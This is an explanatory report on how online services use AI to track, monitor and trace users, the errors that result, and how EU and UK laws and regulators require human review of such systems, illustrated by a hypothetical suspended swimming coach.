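# Human oversight of AI-driven tracking, monitoring and tracing in online services

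## How AI follows and flags users, and where people can intervene

Social networks, games, marketplaces, messaging apps and chatbots use AI to look for rule-breaking and danger among their users. The software scans posts and messages, compares pictures with lists of illegal ones, scores accounts for risk and works out which accounts belong to the same person. People can lose accounts or income because of its findings, some of which reach the police. Human oversight is people's role in running these systems and correcting their mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

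At any point in an AI tracking system, it helps to ask what a person there can see and what they can change. Someone may be able to watch the system closely but have no power to change it, or have that power but see too little to know when to use it.

### Tracking, monitoring and tracing

Tracking means following a person, a device or an account over time or across services. One common form is profiling across sessions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on this in July 2025, titled *Profiling tools for online safety*. One chapter, *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?*, gives the example of a score for how likely an account is to be a bot, which the service updates as new activity comes in. A service can also take a one-off snapshot when someone logs in or sends a message, and delete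 it afterwards. The ICO counts both as profiling. A stored score can carry an old mistake into later decisions, and nobody can check a snapshot once it has been deleted.

Monitoring means scanning content or behaviour for signs of a breach or a risk. For example, a chat service monitors its users when it runs every private message through a detector for grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual abuse), even if it doesn't know who the users are.

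Tracing means linking an event, a file or an account to a person or to other accounts. The streaming platform Twitch introduced a tool for this in 2021. The BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users* reports that the software compares the behaviour and account characteristics of people who try to join a chat with those of banned accounts, and marks suspects as "likely" or "possible" ban evaders. People who come back after a ban tend to have similar usernames, discuss similar topics and write in a similar way. But the software relies only on similarity, and two people in one household can also be similar in many of these ways.

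### Hashes, classifiers and language models

A flag is a mark that a system puts on an item, an account or a person for action or review. A flag is a false positive if what it marks breaks no rule and poses no risk. A false negative is a real breach or danger that the system does not flag. The base rate is the share of all items or people that are what the system looks for, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. If very few users break a rule, precision can be low even when the system rarely flags the rest, because those false positives can still outnumber the correct flags.

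Companies' own figures often measure something other than precision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in October 2026 that it had acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content between January and June, and had found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. The 97% isn't a measure of precision, because a harmless picture that Meta removed by mistake would also count towards it if no user had reported the picture.

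Services use several detection methods, and the errors depend on the method. The oldest method covered here compares files with known ones using hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from a file. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains the two main kinds in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds exact copies with almost no false positives but misses any cropped or resized copy. A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture stays similar. In a simple version, the software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, cuts it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker, which produces a string of 25 digits.

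A picture *s* matches a database if some stored hash *h′* satisfies *d*(PH(*s*), *h′*) ≤ ε, where PH is the hash function, *d* measures how far apart two hashes are, and ε is the largest distance the service counts as a match. With a larger ε, the service catches more altered copies but also more innocent lookalikes.

Hash matching compares images, not the objects in them. In Ofcom's example, similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while very different photographs of one hamburger should not. People can also alter an image to avoid a match or to make a harmless file trigger one. Even a technically perfect match is wrong if the original file never belonged in the database, and a reviewer may have no way of finding that out because, as Ofcom notes, these databases can be hard to scrutinise. The UK's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice* reflects some of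 this caution. Depending on how much assurance a service has in its detection, some matches are only a reason to review the content, while others may lead straight to removal.

A classifier assesses material that is not on any list. Developers train it to recognise patterns in examples, and it then scores new material by how likely it is to break a rule. Its false positives typically resemble a breach on the surface, such as a joke between friends that is worded like a threat. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people report abuse on the chat platform Discord, observes that automated systems often struggle with nuanced incidents and with the differing norms of communities. It would help if classifiers passed such cases to a person, but the EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built in a way to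 hand the case over.

Language-model review is newer. Meta now uses large language models to look for "signposting", meaning advertisements that look harmless but covertly direct people to child abuse material elsewhere. Hash matching can't detect this, and an ordinary classifier may find nothing suspicious in the text. A language model has to infer what the text implies, so it can read a hidden meaning into an innocent advertisement or miss an unfamiliar code word. It can also generate a reason for its decision, but the EDPS also cautions that a coherent explanation can make a flawed output seem credible. Meta gives no error rate for its new detector, so its account doesn't show whether language models make fewer mistakes than the tools they supplement.

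### One account on the chain

Suppose Jonas coaches a junior swimming team and arranges training through a chat and photo service. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps mostly follow the workflows that the ICO sets out for profiling and, in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, for moderation.

The service begins by collecting and keeping Jonas's messages and pictures, his sign-up details, the groups he belongs to, who accepts or rejects his friend requests, and how and where he logs in. It also holds data on his swimmers, and perhaps on parents who have never had an account. Jonas can read the privacy notice. The ICO tells services in *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?* that they are unlikely to be treating users fairly if they don't disclose how they use personal information, though it accepts that users may not expect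 the scale of that use. Jonas can change very little beyond his settings, but an employee can decide that the service shouldn't collect a particular signal, which protects even people who never learn of the decision.

Jonas sometimes logs in on the club's tablet. His predecessor, whom the service banned, used the same tablet, so the software then links their accounts. Jonas sees none of this. An employee could remove the link if the internal tools show which signal produced it.

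The software then scores the user. For example, it might give a grooming risk score of 0.83 out of 1 to an adult who writes to many children, sometimes in the evening, and who appears to be connected to a banned account. It stores the score on his account. If an employee lowers the score by hand but leaves the link to the banned account in place, the next update will raise the score again.

Months earlier, staff had set two thresholds. A case that scores above 0.80 goes to a reviewer, and above 0.95 the software suspends the account immediately. Jonas can't see either number. Whoever changes them changes the outcome for many people without opening a case. If the lower threshold had been 0.85, Jonas would not have been flagged, but neither would a real abuser with the same score.

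The software flags him and sends the case to a reviewer. The EDPS describes social media moderators who must judge flagged material within seconds. This reviewer's screen shows the score, the banned account and three messages out of context. It doesn't show that the group chat is named after the swimming club. She could find this out if she had the time and access.

She can choose from the actions the ICO lists, which range from a warning, through reduced visibility and blocked features, to a temporary or permanent ban. She could stop Jonas from contacting new users while someone takes a longer look, and the service could undo that in a minute if it proved to be a mistake, but she suspends the account instead.

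Jonas knows nothing about any of this until he gets the notice, which names only a child-safety rule. He will naturally defend his messages, because he has no way to know that the tablet put him over the threshold.

On appeal, a second person reviews the decision. If she sees the same screen as the first reviewer, she will probably reach the same result. If Jonas can send her the club's website and she can see the link, she can restore the account. She should also delete the link, because otherwise his next evening message may start the same process again.

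By then, the service may have told an outside authority. Child abuse material is often reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house that receives Meta's reports of what its matching tools identify. For other dangers, the service may contact the emergency services. The ICO gives the example of a system that flags content promoting suicide or self-harm, where a moderator judges whether the user is in immediate danger before the service shares anything. A person at this step can hold back a report or add context to it. After sending the report, the service can send a correction, but it no longer controls what happens to Jonas.

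Real services shorten or rearrange this process. Some act before a person has looked at the content, as the ICO points out, and some use contractors to review it.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe three positions that a person can take towards an AI system. In one of these, called human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. In Jonas's chain, this person could be the reviewer between the flag and the suspension, or a moderator who must approve a report to the police. The appeal reviewer does not strictly count, because she sees the case only after Jonas has lost his account.

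A human on the loop supervises the running system and can step in. For example, an employee might notice that flags have doubled overnight, check a sample of them, and change the threshold or switch the detector off. A human in command decides whether, where and how the service uses the system, including whether it scans private messages or treats a shared device as enough evidence to link two people.

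Twitch's tool mixes these forms of oversight. According to the technology news site Silicon Republic, the software holds back messages from a "likely" evader so that only the streamer and moderators can see them. The streamer and moderators then choose whether to leave the restriction in place, monitor the user or ban them. People are in the loop for the ban but at best on the loop for the blocked message, because the software blocks it before they step in. Streamers can also turn the tool off, which puts them in command of their own channel. Twitch said it doesn't ban people automatically because of the risk of false positives and negatives.

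Human intervention in every decision is often "neither possible nor desirable", according to the guidelines as quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online explainer. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) gives one reason, which is that other people may go on viewing a naked picture while it waits for a reviewer. Less human review may therefore be appropriate where a service has good grounds to trust its matches. More is appropriate where the matching is broad or a mistake would seriously harm the uploader.

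Ofcom also distinguishes review that decides individual cases from review that tests the system. In the second kind, reviewers recheck a sample of past decisions to find patterns of error rather than to settle cases in real time. They should also check material the system did not flag, such as content users have reported. Nobody appeals when the system misses something, so these false negatives would otherwise go unnoticed.

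### Records that expose people and clear them

Jonas can win his appeal only if someone can look up the log that connects two accounts to one tablet, the messages in context, that day's score and threshold, and preferably what the first reviewer had on her screen. The same records show where he trains, whom he writes to and when, and they reveal as much about the children. If the service deletes them, it protects everyone's privacy but destroys the proof that the link was wrong.

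Wang and colleagues found a similar dilemma on Discord, where they interviewed five moderators and seven users. People who report abuse in a private conversation must either disclose more of the conversation or risk having their report fail for lack of evidence, and afterwards they learn little about what the moderators looked at. Screenshots are weak proof, since anyone can copy a username and picture and stage a conversation. Discord also lets users edit or delete their messages, and keeps no history that others can consult. Twelve interviews can't show how common the problem is, but the explanation of how it arises doesn't depend on the sample size. The researchers propose that users choose which messages to disclose while the platform confirms that these are genuine. They acknowledge that users who control the evidence can leave out messages that hurt their case.

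A service can ease the conflict between privacy and tracing by separating users' names from their content. In the ICO's example of a gaming forum, the team that scans uploads sees reference numbers instead of names, and the service stores the information linking the two separately. Fewer employees then know who said what, but an investigator with a good reason can still find out. The data remain personal data because the service can still identify the users.

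Records can also give a false picture of oversight. The entry for Jonas will show that a reviewer confirmed the flag, whether she studied the case for ten minutes or clicked after four seconds. If she agreed mainly because the software had flagged him, the decision was in effect automated, which the EDPS calls "quasi-automation". So wherever a service involves a person in the process, the question is whether that person changes what the software would otherwise have done to people like Jonas.

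## What laws and ethical guidelines require

Several European laws require some online services to involve a person at some stage, but none requires every service to have a person review a flag before it leads to a ban. The laws differ on when a person must be involved, who must provide that person and what the affected user gains. One of them, the EU's AI Act, takes much of its vocabulary from a non-binding document.

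### The 2019 guidelines and the self-assessment list

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* were written by an independent group of experts that the European Commission appointed in 2018. They distinguish between people in the loop, on the loop and in command, and set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

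In "human agency and oversight", agency belongs to the people a system affects, who should know enough about it to make their own decisions and, where possible, to challenge it. Oversight is the job of whoever runs the system. Jonas had almost no agency, because the notice of his suspension didn't mention the shared tablet. Under the guidelines, the form of oversight can vary between systems, but as a rule of thumb, the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. A service whose software suspends accounts on its own would therefore have to test it more thoroughly than one whose software only queues cases for staff.

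The guidelines treat traceability as part of transparency. Here it means being able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, which is different from tracing an account to a person. Developers should document the data, how people labelled it, the algorithm and the system's decisions. This record serves oversight because it lets people find the cause of an error, whereas without it they can only dispute the result. A reviewer who knows that the tablet raised Jonas's score can also look for other accounts that the software linked in the same way.

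In July 2020 the same experts turned the requirements into the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a set of questions that an organisation answers about itself. The organisation states whether people are in the loop, on the loop or in command, whether they have had specific training in oversight, and whether they can abort an operation safely. It also states whether it can trace a decision back to the data and the model or rules behind it. The list can help a conscientious team, but nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers. A company could answer yes to the training question after showing its staff a short video.

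### Duties for companies that build or use high-risk AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines putting a system into service to include a company's first use of its own system. A platform that writes and uses its own AI monitoring software is therefore both provider and deployer. The duties described here apply only if the Act classes the system as high-risk.

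Article 12 requires providers to build systems that automatically record events over their lifetime, so that people can recognise risks and monitor how the system runs. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system safely.

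Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to do these things, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't oblige anyone to examine each output. A system that acts thousands of times a day could probably satisfy the article without anyone looking at individual cases, as long as a competent person can follow what it is doing and step in.

The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, in which software works out who someone is by comparing, for example, their face with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover a delivery app that only checks whether a courier's selfie matches the courier's own profile picture, because such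 one-to-one checks count as verification under the Act.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in its briefing for companies, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. DLA Piper notes that the deployer controls many of the conditions on which oversight depends, such as how much time reviewers get and how the company measures their productivity. A provider can include an override button but has little control over whether managers treat its use as a delay.

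Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system in almost any of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, so someone who learns that a shared tablet counted against them would need another law to get the result changed.

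### Which online monitoring is high-risk

The listed uses are in Annex III of the Act, and much of what online services do to their users isn't among them.

The EU AI Act lists worker monitoring as a high-risk use of AI. The employment entry covers AI that recruits people, decides on promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates how people perform and behave at work. An app that scores its couriers would fall under it. The education entry includes software that watches students for cheating during tests, so it applies to online exam services that use such software. The biometric entry includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Chatbot software that infers distress from typed words alone would therefore fall outside that entry.

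The entry on credit covers AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, except systems that detect financial fraud. A payment service that freezes an account because its software suspects fraud therefore doesn't fall under this entry. But the exception applies only to the credit entry, so the employment entry could still apply if a delivery platform used a fraud score to dismiss couriers.

The law enforcement entries cover systems that the police use or that others use on their behalf. They would not normally cover a private service that scans messages for its own purposes, even if it later reports a user and the report leads to an arrest.

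The high-risk list in Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't cover ordinary content moderation either. Vargas Penagos (2025) recounts in *Platforms on the hook?*, a legal analysis of human involvement in moderation, that the European Parliament tried to add social media recommender systems, which are closely connected to moderation, but the final agreement left them out. An introductory passage of the Act places AI on very large platforms under the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), unless significant risks arise that those rules don't cover. The Commission can extend the high-risk list, so moderation could still be added.

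Software that measures how fast a moderator works may be high-risk because it evaluates a worker, while the software whose flags the moderator checks may not be, even though it can lead to thousands of users losing their accounts. The distinction is defensible because a worker depends on an employer in a way that most users don't depend on a social network. But it makes less sense for someone who earns a living through an account without being the platform's worker.

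A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which worker-scoring software usually does.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act does apply to moderation tools, whether or not they are high-risk. It used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the duty, so companies now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones most. A moderator who checks flags from a system outside the high-risk list therefore has a weaker claim to training than before.

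### GDPR Article 22 and automated decisions

Users whom the AI Act does not cover must rely on other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

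Vargas Penagos argues that this covers content moderation, because users' posts are information about them and users have a contract with the platform. A decision that a user has broken the terms, or to suspend their account, therefore has legal effects. The argument is strong for a suspended account, especially if its owner sells things through it, but weaker when software moves a single comment down a feed, because the service could reply that the contract is intact and the effect trivial.

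Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The conditions are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, so they are relevant to detectors that infer from someone's messages that they may be suicidal.

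The user's safeguards depend on which exception the service can use. If it relies on contract or consent, the user has the right to have a person intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. If it relies on legal authorisation, the authorising law sets the safeguards. Vargas Penagos reads the DSA as such a law, which would mean users can't insist on human review of every moderation decision. He thinks reviewing them all could defeat the purpose of automation because of the cost and staff required. He would let software act alone in uncontroversial cases or where it performs well enough.

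The practical argument is hard to answer for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the legal argument is weaker. The DSA assumes that services use automated moderation and regulates how they disclose it, but no article plainly authorises automated decisions about people. If a court decided that this doesn't count as authorisation under Article 22 of the GDPR, a service would have to rely on contract or consent, and a suspended user could demand human intervention directly. Vargas Penagos also reports that the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA linked heavier reliance on software during the Covid-19 pandemic to more wrongful removals and more appeals. That is a reason to involve people in the process, though not necessarily in every decision.

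A service can also avoid the Article 22 bar by involving a person before the decision takes effect, but European privacy regulators have warned that a company can't escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". Courts have since had to work out how much a score can influence a decision before the person's involvement no longer counts.

### What platforms owe their users under the DSA

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its duties are lightest for services that only transmit data and become heavier as a service does more with its users' content. Its rules on human involvement apply mainly after a decision has been made.

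Article 15 requires providers to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. They must describe the automated tools they use and their purpose, give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, and describe the safeguards and the training they provide for moderators. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The report is for the public, so Jonas can't learn from it whether the software was right about him. The overall error rate can also be much lower than the rate for a particular group, such as adults who coach children.

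Article 17 requires a hosting service to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, cuts off payments or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the rule in question, the ways to challenge the decision, and whether automated tools were used to detect the content or make the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible. A notice like the one Jonas received, which named only a child-safety rule, would probably fall short. It is less clear how much the service would have to disclose about the tablet, because it could argue that fully describing its signals would help real abusers avoid detection.

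Neither article requires a person to take part in the original decision, but Article 20 requires human involvement when a user complains. Online platforms must let users challenge such decisions free of charge for at least six months, and must reverse them without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means.

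Lawyers disagree about how much this requires. According to Vargas Penagos, Griffin and Stallman read it as a call for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who would improve communication with users and the training of the software, rather than for large numbers of reviewers. If an expert only had to check how well the appeals software performs in general, Jonas might never reach anyone who could look at his club's website. The wording suggests that he should be able to, since it prohibits deciding complaints by automation alone. But the article sets no minimum time per case and doesn't list what the person has to read.

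It also does not define "appropriately qualified". An ordinary moderator who can handle a spam complaint may not be qualified to judge a speech full of political metaphor in another language. Vargas Penagos describes a 2023 case in which Meta's systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times for possible incitement. Two reviewers reached opposite conclusions. Policy and subject specialists then decided that the video broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews selected cases, agreed.

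If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and users pay little or nothing to bring a case. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement. A platform can therefore keep an account closed even after a ruling in the user's favour, and the user would then have to go to court.

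The rights under Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public at their request, and small companies are mostly exempt. Private messaging is generally outside this definition, although public groups and open channels may be inside it. Someone banned from a private messenger over a message may therefore have only Article 17, the GDPR and the courts to rely on. If Vargas Penagos is right that the DSA supplies the safeguards under Article 22, those safeguards are weakest for private messaging, where monitoring is most intrusive.

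Reports to the police fall under a separate rule, Article 18, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article doesn't mention a human check before the report is sent.

A few laws add requirements for particular content. The Copyright Directive requires human review of decisions to block or remove uploads, and the EU's highest court has treated this as part of a right to complain. The regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight and verification, in particular when services use technical tools to find such material. It also gives services one hour to comply with an official removal order, except in very exceptional circumstances, and critics quoted by Vargas Penagos fear that this pushes services towards automation. Under the European Media Freedom Act,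 very large platforms must generally give a news outlet their reasons and 24 hours to respond before restricting its content under their terms. Ordinary users get reasons only once the restriction is in place. The Act doesn't mention human reviewers, but it is hard to read an editor's reply properly without them.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

Jonas would have considerably more legal protection if he delivered meals through an app instead of coaching swimmers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through digital labour platforms, and its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees. EU countries must write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

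Articles 7 to 11 cover the system's use, from data collection to disputes. Article 7 prohibits some monitoring altogether, which leaves less data for human reviewers to check for mistakes. A platform may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. Article 8 requires the platform to assess the data-protection risks and to seek the views of workers and their representatives in doing so. Article 9 requires it to inform workers about the monitoring and decision systems, including the grounds on which it may suspend a worker.

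Article 10 of the directive contains the clearest human-in-the-loop rule among these laws. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated systems on workers at least every two years, with enough staff who have the competence and authority to override the software. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding it. Most of the other laws give reviewers the formal power to disagree and rely on them feeling free to use it.

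Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions made or supported by software, and to a contact person with whom they can discuss those decisions. The platform must give workers written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation.

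A couple of weeks can still be a long time for someone without an income. A directive binds companies mainly through national laws, so a courier's protection will depend on how each country words and enforces its version.

### Delays, proposals and the UK's different approach

The high-risk duties in the AI Act aren't in force yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including worker monitoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Older systems still have a grace period, so a private company's system that was in use before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only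 if its design later changes significantly.

Lawmakers say they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. This is plausible, since a company can hardly follow a standard that doesn't exist. But the delay leaves workers without Article 14's protections for more than another year, and the Platform Work Directive will fill that gap only for people who work through platforms.

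Article 22 of the GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of the situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. At present, one can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract when a person could make the decision. The proposal would remove this argument by letting companies rely on the contract exception even in that case, but it would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. Human involvement would therefore move from before the decision to after it, roughly as under the DSA. Until the EU adopts the change, the existing text applies.

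The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may take significant decisions by software alone more freely than in the EU, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data. They must tell the person about such a decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and whoever judges this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can issue regulations on what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

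The UK wording at least makes the quality of the human contribution part of the legal test, but it doesn't settle whether Jonas's first reviewer, who saw a score and three messages out of context, was meaningfully involved.

### What regulators expect of the person

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on a draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft is for organisations that want to know when a human role is substantial enough for a decision to fall outside Article 22. It covers people, technology, process and governance, and the AP warns against treating it as a checklist.

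Its most useful test is whether assessors, the AP's word for the people who review a decision, can consider relevant facts that the algorithm didn't use. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of the AP's examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud. By this test, the review of Jonas's account was weak before the reviewer made any mistake, because her screen didn't show the name of the swimming club.

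The AP recognises that giving reviewers more information can also have drawbacks. The information can expose private matters or bring in the reviewer's own prejudices, and asking for it can burden the person concerned. The AP also acknowledges that people find it hard to defend their judgement against a numerical score. For example, a recruiter who doubts a candidate's leadership after an interview may start to doubt herself if the software gave the candidate a 9.

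In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the research literature. The system must give the operator a means to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. To show that a power to override may not work in practice, the EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to override the categories, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. To illustrate the condition on intentions, the EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which staff processed automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume. Both examples come from public administration, but a moderation contractor with hourly quotas could easily create the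 same pressures.

The guidance states that it offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) likewise describes itself as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal compliance test. It is still far more concrete than the laws. Under the checklist, operators should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. More than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The screen should hide sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

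Having two people independently review every qualifying account ban would be expensive for a large platform, because it roughly doubles the staff hours for each one. The checklist also recommends a maximum workload without specifying a figure, although that is the number that matters most to moderators. A quota of a thousand cases a shift would therefore technically comply.

It recommends that managers track how often staff override the software, which is sensible, but the results are easy to misread. As DLA Piper observes, very few overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that people have stopped questioning it. Many overrides may result from bad calibration, poor training or a confusing screen. The EDPS is firm that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm shouldn't be in use until it has been fixed.

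A platform wouldn't break the law merely by ignoring all this guidance. But the guidance is still likely to matter in disputes, because the binding texts don't define words like "competence", "authority" and "qualified", so a regulator or judge has to look elsewhere for their meaning.

### The rules side by side

| Law | Trigger | Human role | Remedy for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 26 and 86 (high-risk duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027) | High-risk use, such as worker monitoring; not most content moderation | Competent staff can understand, override and stop the system; two people confirm remote biometric matches | Explanation of the system's role; no right to a new decision |
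| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person intervenes on request under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise the authorising law sets the safeguards | Right to state one's case and contest the decision under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person intervenes on request | Information, representations and a right to contest |
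| DSA, Article 15 | Content moderation by a provider that isn't exempt for its size | None in individual cases | None; the public gets a report with error indicators |
| DSA, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts content, payments or an account | None required | Statement of reasons, including any use of automation |
| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | A user disputes an online platform's decision | Qualified staff supervise complaint decisions, which can't be solely automated | Reversal if the complaint is justified; then a non-binding outside ruling |
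| Platform Work Directive, Articles 7 to 11 (due in national law by 2 December 2026) | Automated monitoring of, or decisions about, platform workers | A person takes suspension and termination decisions; staff evaluate the systems every two years | Written reasons, a reply to a review request within two weeks, and correction or compensation |

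## How courts decide whether human involvement is real

When someone challenges an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the company can reply that one of its employees or another company made the decision. European courts have therefore had to decide how much a person must contribute for that reply to succeed. In criminal cases, American courts have addressed the narrower question of whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software reported but no employee had viewed.

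### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answers national courts' questions about EU law but leaves the case itself to the national judges. Lawyers usually call its *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) judgment the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics.

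A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden.

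The German court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the CJEU said that it was. The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The article also requires the decision to have significant effects, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

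The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have said it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

After this ruling, a company can't escape Article 22 by describing its score as advice. The clearest parallel among online services is a firm that sells fraud scores to marketplaces. If the marketplaces close nearly every account with a bad score, the firm is probably making automated decisions about people who have never heard of it. The service that suspended Jonas calculated its own score, so it couldn't blame another company. But a court might apply the same reasoning if the reviewers suspended almost everyone the software sent them.

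The test is imprecise because the CJEU gave no percentage. A high rate of agreement with the software is also ambiguous, since it can come from accurate software as well as passive reviewers. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how banks use the scores. The CJEU didn't examine what the banks' employees did, so the ruling offers little help in telling careful reviewers from passive ones.

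The CJEU also said that a law authorising automated decisions must itself give people at least the right to human intervention, to state their view and to challenge the decision. Even if Vargas Penagos is right that the DSA is such a law, a user who asks for human intervention after a significant automated moderation decision now has a strong argument for getting it. This matters most on private messengers, whose users generally can't rely on the DSA's complaint system.

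### What a company has to explain

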